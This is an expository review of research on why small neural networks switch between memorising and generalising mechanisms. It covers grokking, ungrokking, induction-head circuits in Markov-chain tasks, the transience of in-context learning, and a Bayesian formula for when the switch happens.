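The theorem identifies the arrangement with the lowest total penalty, but gradient descent may have trouble reaching it. At $k = 3$, moving output from memory to the rule at first raises the penalty. The rise is only 0.03% with 500 examples but about 16% with 60, so a network could get stuck in memorisation even though the rule has a lower penalty. Real networks take much longer to grok as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues list the reason as an open question.

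### Three tests

Varma and colleagues compared the weights each circuit needs by training networks that contained only one of the two. For pure memorisation, they gave the training sums random answers, which no rule can predict. For generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which circles accounted for more than 95% of the output. They varied the strength of weight decay to vary the size of the weights, then compared the norms (the overall size of the weights) of networks with equal logits. As they had predicted, the norm rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones. However, the random starting weights also made a large difference, and the most efficient memorising networks had smaller norms than the generalising ones at equal logits.

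Random answers may make real sums seem harder to memorise than they are. Since $a + b = b + a$, a network could store each pair once and memorise only slightly more than half of the list. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) accounted for this by giving both orders of a sum the same random answer. It found that larger networks could memorise more of the 12,769 sums, so the critical size may depend on the network as well as the task. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites a consistent finding that larger language models need more data before they generalise.

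The account also predicts that a network will abandon a rule that still works if its training set shrinks below the critical size, because memorising should then be more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the circles, then continuing the training on a small subset. The circles still gave the correct answer for every sum in the subset, but when the subset was below the critical size, the networks returned to memorising. Their accuracy on the other sums collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. Networks often lose an old ability when they are trained on new data, but here the researchers had only removed data.

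Final test accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory predicts. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on other modular arithmetic tasks and on permutation tasks, and in most of them the threshold was again independent of weight decay. I see no obvious way that the difficulty of learning the rule could explain this threshold, since the network had already learned the rule.

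At the critical size, the theory allows either that one circuit dominates or that a mixture remains and produces middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking. One reached 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data (epochs) before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, chosen as an illustration, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped.

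Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows it but does not require it. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalised fully with more training, so some of those mixtures may have been temporary. A one-layer transformer applies several weight matrices in sequence, and counting them would put $k$ above 2, in which case the theorem predicts one circuit rather than a mixture. The transformer's circuits may share weights, which would violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

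The amount of data a network needs to reach a given test accuracy can depend on its starting weights. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while networks that started with the circles ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the two mechanisms, the starting point would not matter. For small datasets, the networks that started with the circles also reached a lower training loss, so the ones that started from random weights had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

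### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, because it relies on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without it, though more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of the two. Lyu and Li provided some theoretical support for this in 2019, when they showed that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay increases the margin relative to the size of the weights. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

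*When Data Falls Short* (2025) explicitly disputes the efficiency account. Its networks learned modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and they grokked even though their norm rose throughout training. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, but it is less clear that this refutes the efficiency account. That account compares the sizes of circuits at equal output, which the total norm doesn't measure. Without weight decay, nothing stops the logits from growing, so the total norm would rise whichever circuit was taking over.

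With weight decay, the weight norm usually falls. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), it was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that had a delay between the two. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar norms at grokking in five networks of equal width, and concluded that the generalising solution becomes accessible below a threshold norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considered it unclear whether the norm causes the delay or only changes along with it.

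*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) offers causal evidence that the weight norm controls the length of the delay. But it finds that the norm changes the rate of progress, which does not fit a hard threshold. It links the norm to the formation of circles only by timing, without intervening on the circles. Golechha, cited in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found grokking outside the usual range of norms and concluded that the norm alone can't explain it.

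Experiments that change how networks learn give more direct support for the role of weight decay. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many *learning rules*, each combining a method for computing each neuron's learning signal with a method for turning that signal into weight changes. Networks trained with rules that passed errors back through fixed random connections, or used only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training data but still had near-zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs, while those trained with most ordinary optimisers grokked.

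Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in directions that have no effect on the training outputs. Weight decay normally removes this weight because doing so does not raise the training loss, but a learning signal that is not a true gradient can hold it in place. The remaining amount averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 under the learning rules that produced grokking, and between 26 and 135 under those that produced only memorisation. This fits the view that weight decay clears away the memorised solution. The measure distinguished between these two groups of rules, but it did not predict which runs under the same rule would grok.

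### Lazy and rich training

Another explanation of grokking concerns how much a network changes its features, the quantities that its inner layers compute from the input. In *lazy* training, the weights move so little that the features stay close to their random initial values, and the network only learns how to combine them, much as a linear model would. In *rich* training, the features also change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a grokking network first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

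On this account, a delay occurs when the initial features are poorly matched to the task, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that test loss follows training loss from the start. Kumar and colleagues found evidence for the same transition in one-layer transformers and in networks that classify handwritten digits.

*Position* reports that the delay disappears when researchers start a network outside the lazy regime, which they can do by shrinking its initial weights, scaling down its output or scaling up the targets. This is good evidence about the delay, and it may explain why the generalising circuit is slow to appear, which Varma and colleagues' account does not.

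The two explanations are compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through other solutions that fit the data towards one with a small norm. Without weight decay, the change comes later and is less sharp. Laziness alone doesn't easily explain ungrokking, though, because it gives no clear reason why a network that already has the right features should lose them when trained on a smaller dataset.

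### Competition between circles

A network can build the generalising circuit from many possible circles. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies how it ends up with only a few of them. In addition modulo 59, there are 29 possible circles. All of them are faintly present in the random starting embedding, but only three to five usually survive training.

Efficiency cannot easily explain which circles survive. Because 59 is prime, relabelling the numbers turns any circle into any other, so none is inherently more efficient. Circles that started stronger were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and chance of survival across different random embeddings. When Ding and colleagues made one circle much stronger than the rest before training, it almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.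 A simple classifier using each circle's initial strength and early growth predicted which circles would survive with 83.8% accuracy.

The circles also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one from the computation, the network could not do modular addition. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. The most efficient solution is therefore a group of circles, and groups may differ in efficiency even though single circles don't. Varma and colleagues suspect that this explains why networks with different starting weights needed different norms to produce the same output.

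### Changing only the learning rule

A network can also reorganise a circuit while it keeps the same mechanism. Ordinary training left the circles in Sager and colleagues' networks concentrated in some of the neurons. To measure this, they took the size $a_j$ of the weights that lead out of each neuron $j$ in a layer of $n$ neurons, and calculated the *participation*

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

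This measure is 1 if all $n$ neurons in a layer have equally large outgoing weights and $1/n$ if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Ordinary training gave about 0.60 in a layer of 256 neurons, the same value as if 154 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

They then changed the learning rule so that every neuron's gradient in the layer had the same length but kept its original direction. They trained a network with the ordinary rule for 20,000 epochs, then with the new one for another 30,000. Participation rose from 0.613 to 0.991, although the task and the data had not changed. In a separate run of the experiment, participation passed 0.95 within 300 epochs. Test accuracy was 99.7% at the end. Switching from the new rule to the ordinary one lowered participation from 0.990 to 0.722, and it was still falling when the run ended. Networks that kept the same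 rule barely changed.

These networks did not switch mechanisms in the sense that matters for grokking. Sager and colleagues confirmed that networks trained with either rule used circles rather than the "pizza" alternative. The concentrated and spread-out circuits also had nearly the same total norm (26.1 and 26.7) and nearly the same average margin (5.0 and 5.2). The two circuits were therefore almost equally efficient, and the learning rule determined which one formed.

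Weight decay was again important. The ordinary rule adds the pull towards zero to each neuron's gradient before the optimiser rescales both, so a neuron with a weak gradient mostly shrinks and drops out of use. Sager and colleagues tested this by leaving the gradients alone and adjusting only the decay for each neuron, which again gave a participation of 0.993. When they adjusted gradient and decay together, keeping their ratio the same, participation was 0.574.

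The arrangement affected how quickly the networks learned a new task. A network with a concentrated circuit learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for one with a spread-out circuit and 1,410 for one that started from scratch. Much of the advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. When Sager and colleagues removed them from a concentrated network, it still added as accurately as before, but it took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652.

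## What does a switch look like inside a small transformer?

Modular addition has a single rule, but Park and colleagues trained networks on many tasks. Each sequence came from one of a set of Markov chains, and the input had no label identifying the chain. These networks have only two layers, so researchers could also trace their circuits before and after a switch.

### Four ways to predict the next state

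Each chain has ten states and a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of moving from any state to any other in one step. Park and colleagues drew between 4 and 2,048 tables at random before training and kept them fixed. At each training step they generated new sequences of 512 states from these chains. Sequences almost never repeated, so memorising them would not have helped, but the network could memorise the tables. Park and colleagues tested the network on new sequences from the training chains and on sequences from newly drawn chains, which are out of distribution.

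Park and colleagues call the memorising mechanisms *retrieval*, because they look up a stored table, and the generalising ones *inference*. Single-state inference predicts each state in proportion to how often it has occurred so far. Pair inference uses

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{1+n_{ij}}{k+n_i},$$

where $i$ is the current state, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. The extra 1 and $k$ keep the estimate above zero for transitions that have not occurred yet. Retrieval uses

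$$P(j \mid i) = \sum_c w_c\, T_c(i \to j),$$

where $T_c$ is the table of training chain $c$. The weight $w_c$ is proportional to how common the chain is in training, multiplied by how probable it makes the sequence. Pair retrieval calculates that probability from the transitions. Single-state retrieval ignores the order and uses only how often each chain visits each state in the long run.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two equally common training chains. One changes state with a chance of 0.9 at every step, and the other with a chance of 0.2. The network sees A B A B A. Two of the five states are B, so single-state inference gives B a 0.4 chance of coming next. B followed A both times, so pair inference gives B a chance of (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The four changes have a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 under the first chain and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 under the second, so pair retrieval puts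 99.8% of the weight on the first chain and gives B a chance of 0.90. Single-state retrieval can't distinguish the chains, because both spend half their time in each state, so it averages 0.9 and 0.2 to get 0.55.

On an unfamiliar chain, a longer sequence helps inference more than retrieval. If the true chance of a change is 0.7, pair inference approaches 0.7. Pair retrieval can only mix the two training chains' values, 0.9 and 0.2, and after about 100 steps it has almost always settled near 0.9. If the true chance is 0.6, the two training chains fit almost equally badly, so retrieval takes much longer to settle near 0.9. After 1,000 steps, about one sequence in ten would still favour the 0.2 chain.

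With ten states, more context can even make retrieval worse on unfamiliar chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of large tables. Retrieval averages over many training tables when the sequence is short and settles on the closest one as the sequence grows. For random tables of this size, the closest training table is usually a worse match for a new chain than the average of all the training tables.

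On a training chain, pair retrieval is the best of the four mechanisms. Identifying one chain out of 128 takes 7 bits, while inference requires estimating 90 probabilities, nine for each of the ten states. When Gibson and colleagues compared the ideal mechanisms on 128 chains, pair retrieval was close to its best after about 100 states. Pair inference became comparable only after about 10,000, far more than any training sequence contained. A network that has learned pair inference can therefore still lower its training loss by memorising the tables.

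### When each mechanism dominates

Park and colleagues compared networks after 839 training steps. The ones trained on few chains predicted the training chains well and new chains badly. The error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains grew, then dropped abruptly at 64. Above 64, the networks predicted new chains almost as well as training chains.

The change during training was also abrupt with 128 chains. At around 600 steps, the network began to use pairs, and its predictions for both training chains and new chains suddenly improved. Later, its predictions for new chains got worse again while those for training chains continued to improve. Estimates from a run with 64 chains explain this difference by showing that pair inference's share of the output slowly fell after about 1,000 steps as pair retrieval's share rose.

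Two further tests support this reading. In one, Park and colleagues gave a network sequences from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training tables and with an equal number of unseen tables. Predictions made by inference should be equally close to both sets, while those made by retrieval should be closer to the training tables. In the other, they searched for stored tables in the last MLP, where each neuron raises the scores of some next states and lowers others. They found neurons whose effect matched a row of a training table after the return to pair retrieval but not while pair inference dominated, though they call this evidence preliminary.

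The number of chains needed to produce pair inference depends partly on how easily the network can store the tables. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as the standard one, though it also trained for fewer steps because Park and colleagues gave all networks the same amount of computation. When the chains had only two states, and so only two free probabilities each, pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

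### The circuit behind each mechanism

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in a similar two-layer network with one attention block and one MLP per layer. They divided the network into 23 connections, ablated each in turn, and kept those whose ablation changed the predictions most.

In both single-state circuits, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence to compute the frequency of each state. In the inference circuit, the first MLP turns these frequencies directly into a prediction, and the current state plays almost no part. In the retrieval circuit, the two MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state to look up a row of a stored table.

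Pair inference uses an *induction head*, a circuit that researchers had already found in large language models. At each position, the first attention layer adds a copy of the previous state. The second layer attends to positions where that copy matches the current state and reads the states there. In the sequence A B A B A, the current state is A. The second and fourth positions both follow an A and hold B, so the circuit predicts B. If different states had followed A, the average over the matches would give their frequencies.

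Pair retrieval also begins with a first layer that attends to the previous state, but then the circuits differ. The first MLP acts as an encoder, turning each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the average a *task vector*, because it identifies the chain. The second MLP is the decoder, which combines the task vector with the current state to produce the prediction:

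$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\lambda$ is the encoder, $\varphi_n$ is the task vector and $\psi$ is the decoder.

The circuit needs the first MLP because the encoder has to be nonlinear. If the encoder only added a vector for the earlier state to one for the later state, the pairs AB and BA would have the same total as AA and BB, and the average could not distinguish a chain that keeps changing state from one that rarely does.

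| Mechanism | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Chance of B after A B A B A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | averages over the sequence | no role | 0.40 |
| Single-state retrieval | averages over the sequence | minor role | 0.55 |
| Pair inference | attends to the previous state | looks for matches to the current state | 0.75 |
| Pair retrieval | attends to the previous state | averages over the sequence | 0.90 |

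Gibson and colleagues could follow these differences during training by measuring attention. They recorded how much attention the first layer gives to the previous state, and how much the second layer gives to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. They also calculated the effective number of positions that each layer attends to,

$$n_A = e^H, \qquad H = -\sum_i A_i \log A_i,$$

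where $A_i$ is the share of attention on position $i$. This is 256 if a layer spreads its attention evenly over 256 positions, and 1 if it attends to a single position. When a network begins to use pairs, attention to the previous state rises sharply and the first layer's effective number collapses. In the second layer, the effective number is low for pair inference and high for pair retrieval. Attention alone can't separate the two single-state mechanisms, because they differ mainly in what the MLPs do with the average. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the predictions or the traced connections.

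The best evidence that the task vector determines which table the network uses comes from activation patching. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table.

The evidence for the rest of the retrieval circuit is less complete. Gibson and colleagues traced it in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same connections performed poorly on their own, and many more were needed to restore performance. Patching the task vector still worked in both networks. The larger cases therefore seem to have the encoder, pool and decoder, plus connections missing from the simple diagram.

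### Why the induction head appears suddenly

The two parts of an induction head are of little use alone. The second layer can't match the current state to copies that the first layer hasn't made, and the copies don't help until the second layer reads them. Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer without MLPs. Two numbers describe nearly all of the change in this model: $\delta$, which sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly the second layer attends to matches. When both are near zero, the main benefit depends on the product $\beta\delta$, so increasing only one of them barely lowers the loss.

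Small regularities in the data help the network leave this flat region. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. Another weak correlation raises $\beta$. Once both numbers are large enough, attention becomes sharply focused and the loss drops steeply.

To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removed the tendency to return but left the other correlation intact. As they had predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The circuit therefore grows for a long time before the loss suddenly drops.

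### A race between circuits

The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. With few chains, the network therefore learns retrieval before the induction head can form, and with many chains the induction head forms first. Gibson and colleagues put the threshold at about 94 chains, higher than the 64 in Park and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Park and colleagues compared predictions at one point in training, on longer sequences, while Gibson and colleagues asked whether an induction head formed at any point.

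To explain why the faster circuit wins outright, Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two circuits:

$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ if circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The learning signal for circuit $a$ is scaled by $\vartheta$ and the signal for circuit $b$ by $1-\vartheta$, so if $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, circuit $b$ receives only a tenth of the signal it would receive alone. A circuit that is ahead early can therefore hold back one that would eventually predict better, much as an established colour rule holds back a shape rule.

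This account predicts few intermediate outcomes near the threshold, and Gibson and colleagues found few. They trained 64 networks, each with different random starting weights, on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

They also changed how fast the network learns each mechanism. Pair inference needs the first layer to attend to the previous state, and slowing how fast that attention is learned roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which makes memorising much faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing the attention is the cleaner test because it changes only how fast one part learns, not what the network computes. It should not have moved the threshold if the threshold depended only on which mechanism predicts better once learned.

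### The limit on memorising

Just above 94 chains, the network forms an induction head first and uses pair inference, but pair retrieval would still give a lower training loss. With enough training, the network switches to pair retrieval. The switch takes longer when there are more chains.

Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks took, after pair inference appeared, to bring the training loss below the lowest value that pair inference allows. A network can do this only by memorising. The delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that the fitted curve becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Beyond that number, they expect the network to use pair inference indefinitely. The share of chains that networks memorised fell as the number of chains grew, and a straight line fitted to those results reaches zero at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations. The threshold is hard to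 observe directly because a network that has not switched by the end of a run might still switch later.

The network's size makes such a limit plausible. Its matrices contain about 90,000 weights, while 7,000 tables contain 630,000 free probabilities. To find out which part of the network sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the retrieval circuit and varied its parts. A deeper encoder made almost no difference. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, and enlarging the task vector raised it roughly exponentially until the vector reached about 100 numbers. The difficulty therefore lies more in turning the task vector into the right probabilities than in recognising the chain.

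The same minimal circuit could also generalise. It approached ideal pair inference without an induction head when it had a very large number of training chains and task vectors of about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a network is memorising just because it has an encoder, a pool and a decoder; they also need to know what the task vector contains. In the full networks that used retrieval, the task vector seemed to encode which training chain was likely, rather than the pair frequencies.

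### Transience

*Transience* occurs when a generalising mechanism appears and then fades while training continues on the same kind of data. Chan and colleagues observed some cases of it in 2022, but some of their training sequences contained no useful examples, so the network had to memorise to answer them. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues showed that transience also occurs when in-context learning is enough to answer every training sequence.

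In one experiment, transformers received sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight images always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

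To test for in-context learning, Singh and colleagues relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence, which made the memorised labels useless. To test for memorised labels, they removed the matching images. In-context accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy without matching images increased very slowly. The training loss fell throughout. Chan and colleagues had not seen the decline on this kind of data because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

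Deeper networks were no more likely to keep in-context learning. Increasing the number of characters slowed its decline, which resembles the longer delay with more Markov chains. Making some characters moderately more common than others also slowed it, but a very uneven distribution prevented in-context learning from appearing at all.

This switch runs in the opposite direction to grokking and, unlike ungrokking, happens without removing any data. One explanation, based on Park and colleagues' results, is that the memorising mechanism is slower to learn but gradually takes over because it fits the training data better. In Singh and colleagues' networks, a penalty on large weights, at least up to a certain strength, reduced transience and may have eliminated it. That would fit the efficiency account if a general copying rule needs less weight than 1,600 stored labels, but the experiment did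 not compare the two circuits' weights.

### Rival mechanisms that share a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used two-layer transformers without MLPs to study why in-context learning appears at all if memorising eventually wins. Each training sequence contained two labelled characters and a third image to label, which always matched one of the two. Each of the 12,800 characters had a fixed label.

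Singh and colleagues first found that these networks replace in-context learning with a limited form of memorisation, which they call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network has memorised which label belongs to which character, but it can use that knowledge only to choose between the labels in the sequence. When the correct label was missing, the trained networks performed barely above chance. When it was present but attached to the wrong image, they chose it 98.7% of the time.

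A test with swapped labels shows which mechanism dominates. If characters X and Y normally have the labels 24 and 25, the test sequence gives X the label 25 and Y the label 24, then ends with X for the network to label. A network using in-context learning outputs 25, while one using the memorised association outputs 24. Early in training, the networks used the label from the sequence. Later, their answers were split about evenly between the two labels, and by the end they always gave the memorised one.

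In both mechanisms, heads in the second layer attend to one of the labels and copy it to the output, but the first layer supplies different information. During in-context learning, first-layer heads attend to the previous position, so each label carries information about the image before it. The second layer can then pick the label whose image matches the new one. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues think each label then carries something like a typical image of its usual character, which the second layer can match in the same way, but they could not verify this directly.

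One experiment tested where the switch happens by combining weights from different points in the same training run. Networks from earlier in the run, when given the second layer from the end of training, still showed the original rise and fall of in-context learning, except at the very beginning. But freezing the first layer at some point in the run kept the behaviour as it was at that point, even as the second layer continued to change. This is strong evidence that the switch happens in the first layer and that both mechanisms use the same second layer.

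Sharing the second layer with the competing mechanism helps in-context learning appear. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network struggled to learn. When they copied in the second layer from the end of a normal run and kept it fixed, the network learned quickly, even though that layer had by then become part of the competing mechanism.

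That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from networks for which in-context learning had never been useful. These layers helped only if they were taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Layers taken earlier were not developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialised. The two mechanisms also compete. Once a network had fully learned the memorised associations, in-context learning did not appear even when the data allowed it.

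Singh and colleagues captured both effects in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\ell_1(a,b,c) + \mu\big)\,\ell_2(d,b,c) + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell_1$ is the error of in-context learning and $\ell_2$ is the error of its rival. Both need $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. In-context learning also uses $a$, and the rival also uses $d$. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, which represents competition for the first layer. If $\mu$ is above zero, only the rival can bring the loss to zero. In the simulation, $d$ contained 160 numbers and $a$ only 20, which made the rival slower to learn. In-context learning therefore appeared first, then disappeared as $d$ developed.

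If $\mu$ is zero, both mechanisms can reach zero loss, and the faster one should remain. Singh and colleagues created this situation in real data by making the matching image in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label, so the network no longer had to recognise two different drawings of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like those from 2023, but it fades much more slowly at that size, so it could still decline later.

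Mechanisms can also share the first layer rather than the second. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, pair inference and pair retrieval both rely on a first layer that attends to the previous state, while the second layer changes from matching to averaging. Learning pair inference could therefore build a first layer that later helps pair retrieval, but their experiments on competition did not test this.

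## What decides when the switch comes, and can it be calculated in advance?

When small transformers learn from many tasks, a generalising mechanism often appears first and later gives way to a memorising one. The switch comes later when there are more tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for its timing, based on how well each mechanism predicts the training data and how long a description each needs.

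### A formula for the switching time

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts each new observation. Here the two hypotheses are the two mechanisms, and the observations come from training. The quantity of interest is the log odds,

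$$\eta = \log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})},$$

which is zero when the two are equally probable and positive when memorising is ahead.

On average, each observation adds the *loss gap* $\Delta L$ to $\eta$. The loss gap is the generalising mechanism's loss on the training tasks minus the memorising mechanism's loss. Memorising almost always predicts the training tasks better, so the gap is positive and evidence for memorising builds up. After $N$ observations, a perfect reasoner would have accumulated $N\,\Delta L$ of evidence on average.

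A network learns less than that from each training step, and its progress slows down. The first assumption is that its loss falls as a power law,

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{a}},$$

where $N$ is now the number of training steps, $A$ is a constant and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The sum of the terms $A/n^a$ over the first $N$ steps grows in proportion to $N^{1-a}$. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count $N$ steps as only $gN^{1-a}$ observations, where the constant $g$ depends on the network's starting loss and the training settings. With $a = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, 10,000 steps count as 100 observations, and it takes 40,000 steps to reach 200.

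The second assumption is that networks prefer mechanisms with short descriptions. Before any evidence, a mechanism that takes $K$ bits to describe has a probability proportional to $2^{-K^b}$. If $b$ were 1, every extra bit would halve the probability, and a smaller $b$ makes the penalty milder. The memorising mechanism usually has the longer description, because it includes a table of all the training tasks. Its handicap is the *complexity gap*,

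$$C = \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,b} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,b}\big).$$

The log odds are the evidence minus the handicap:

$$\eta = g\,N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - C.$$

The mechanisms are level when $\eta = 0$, which gives the switching time

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{g\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}.$$

Suppose $a = 0.5$, $g = 1$, the loss gap is 0.1 and the complexity gap is 10. The network needs the equivalent of 100 observations, so it switches at step 10,000. Doubling the complexity gap moves the switch to step 40,000, and halving the loss gap as well moves it to step 160,000.

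Each added task lengthens the table, which raises the complexity gap. It also makes it more likely that some task in the table closely resembles the right answer for any new task, so the two mechanisms' predictions become more similar and the loss gap shrinks. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

The formula also describes how gradually the switch happens. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the network's output is a weighted average of the two mechanisms' outputs, with memorising given a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. In the first example, this weight is 5% at step 5,000, 50% at step 10,000 and 98% at step 20,000. With a complexity gap of 20, the switch comes later but is more abrupt relative to $N^*$. Halfway to $N^*$, memorising has a weight of only 0.3%, compared with 5% in the first example.

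Small errors in $a$ cause large errors in $N^*$. In the first example, the switch comes at about step 4,300 if $a$ is 0.45 and at about step 28,000 if it is 0.55. Predicting when the switch will come therefore requires a very accurate estimate of how fast the network learns.

### Tests on three kinds of task

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings. In the first, each task is an urn with its own mix of balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. It can work out which training urn the balls came from, or count the balls drawn so far. The second setting is linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of weights that turns inputs into noisy outputs. The memorising mechanism averages the training tasks' weights according to how well they fit the examples. The generalising mechanism is *ridge regression*, a standard method that estimates the weights from the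 examples alone. In the third setting, the network labels a noisy version of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. It can copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training.

They estimated each mechanism's description length by writing it as a short computer program, adding any stored data and compressing the whole with four standard methods, then used the smallest result as $K$. They calculated the loss gap directly from the ideal mechanisms and chose $a$, $b$ and $g$ to match the outputs of trained networks. Each fit covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, at many points during training. They used 80% of these combinations of run and training point for fitting and kept 20% for checking.

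Wurgaft and colleagues tried 72 combinations of sequence length, task size and network width, and across them the predicted outputs were close to the real ones. In linear regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the urns, the mean rank correlation between predicted and real outputs was 0.97, and in classification the mean agreement rate was 0.92. Three adjustable numbers are few for so many training runs, and the fit got worse when the researchers removed any one of them. Park and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a separate set of shares for each number of chains and each point in training.

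Wider MLP layers made the networks memorise more, and the best value of $b$ fell exponentially with width. In the formula, a larger network therefore has a smaller penalty for a long description. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a wider network needed many more Markov chains before it generalised. But it also means that the numbers fitted to one network don't apply to another. To calculate the switching time for a new kind of network, researchers would first have to train several networks of that kind, or assume that the trend in $b$ continues.

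Predicting a late switch was harder than reproducing the overall pattern. To observe late switches, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. They also lowered the learning rate, which scales each weight change, as training went on. The switching time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but the last two switches they observed departed from the predicted curve because the networks' progress towards memorising had slowed.

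With a constant learning rate, the networks levelled off before they had fully adopted the memorising mechanism, although under the formula its share should approach 100%. Lowering the rate helped in some runs but not others. In linear regression, it helped when the learning rate had been built up over the first 500 steps of training, but not over the first 5,000. The formula can't explain this difference unless the longer build-up changes $a$ or $g$.

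### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training. At $N = 0$, it gives almost all the weight to the generalising mechanism, although an untrained network can't generalise yet. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two mechanisms describes the network well, and they use a rule of thumb to decide when that is. The formula also covers only two mechanisms. Wurgaft and colleagues expect it could be extended to Park and colleagues' four, but they did not try this.

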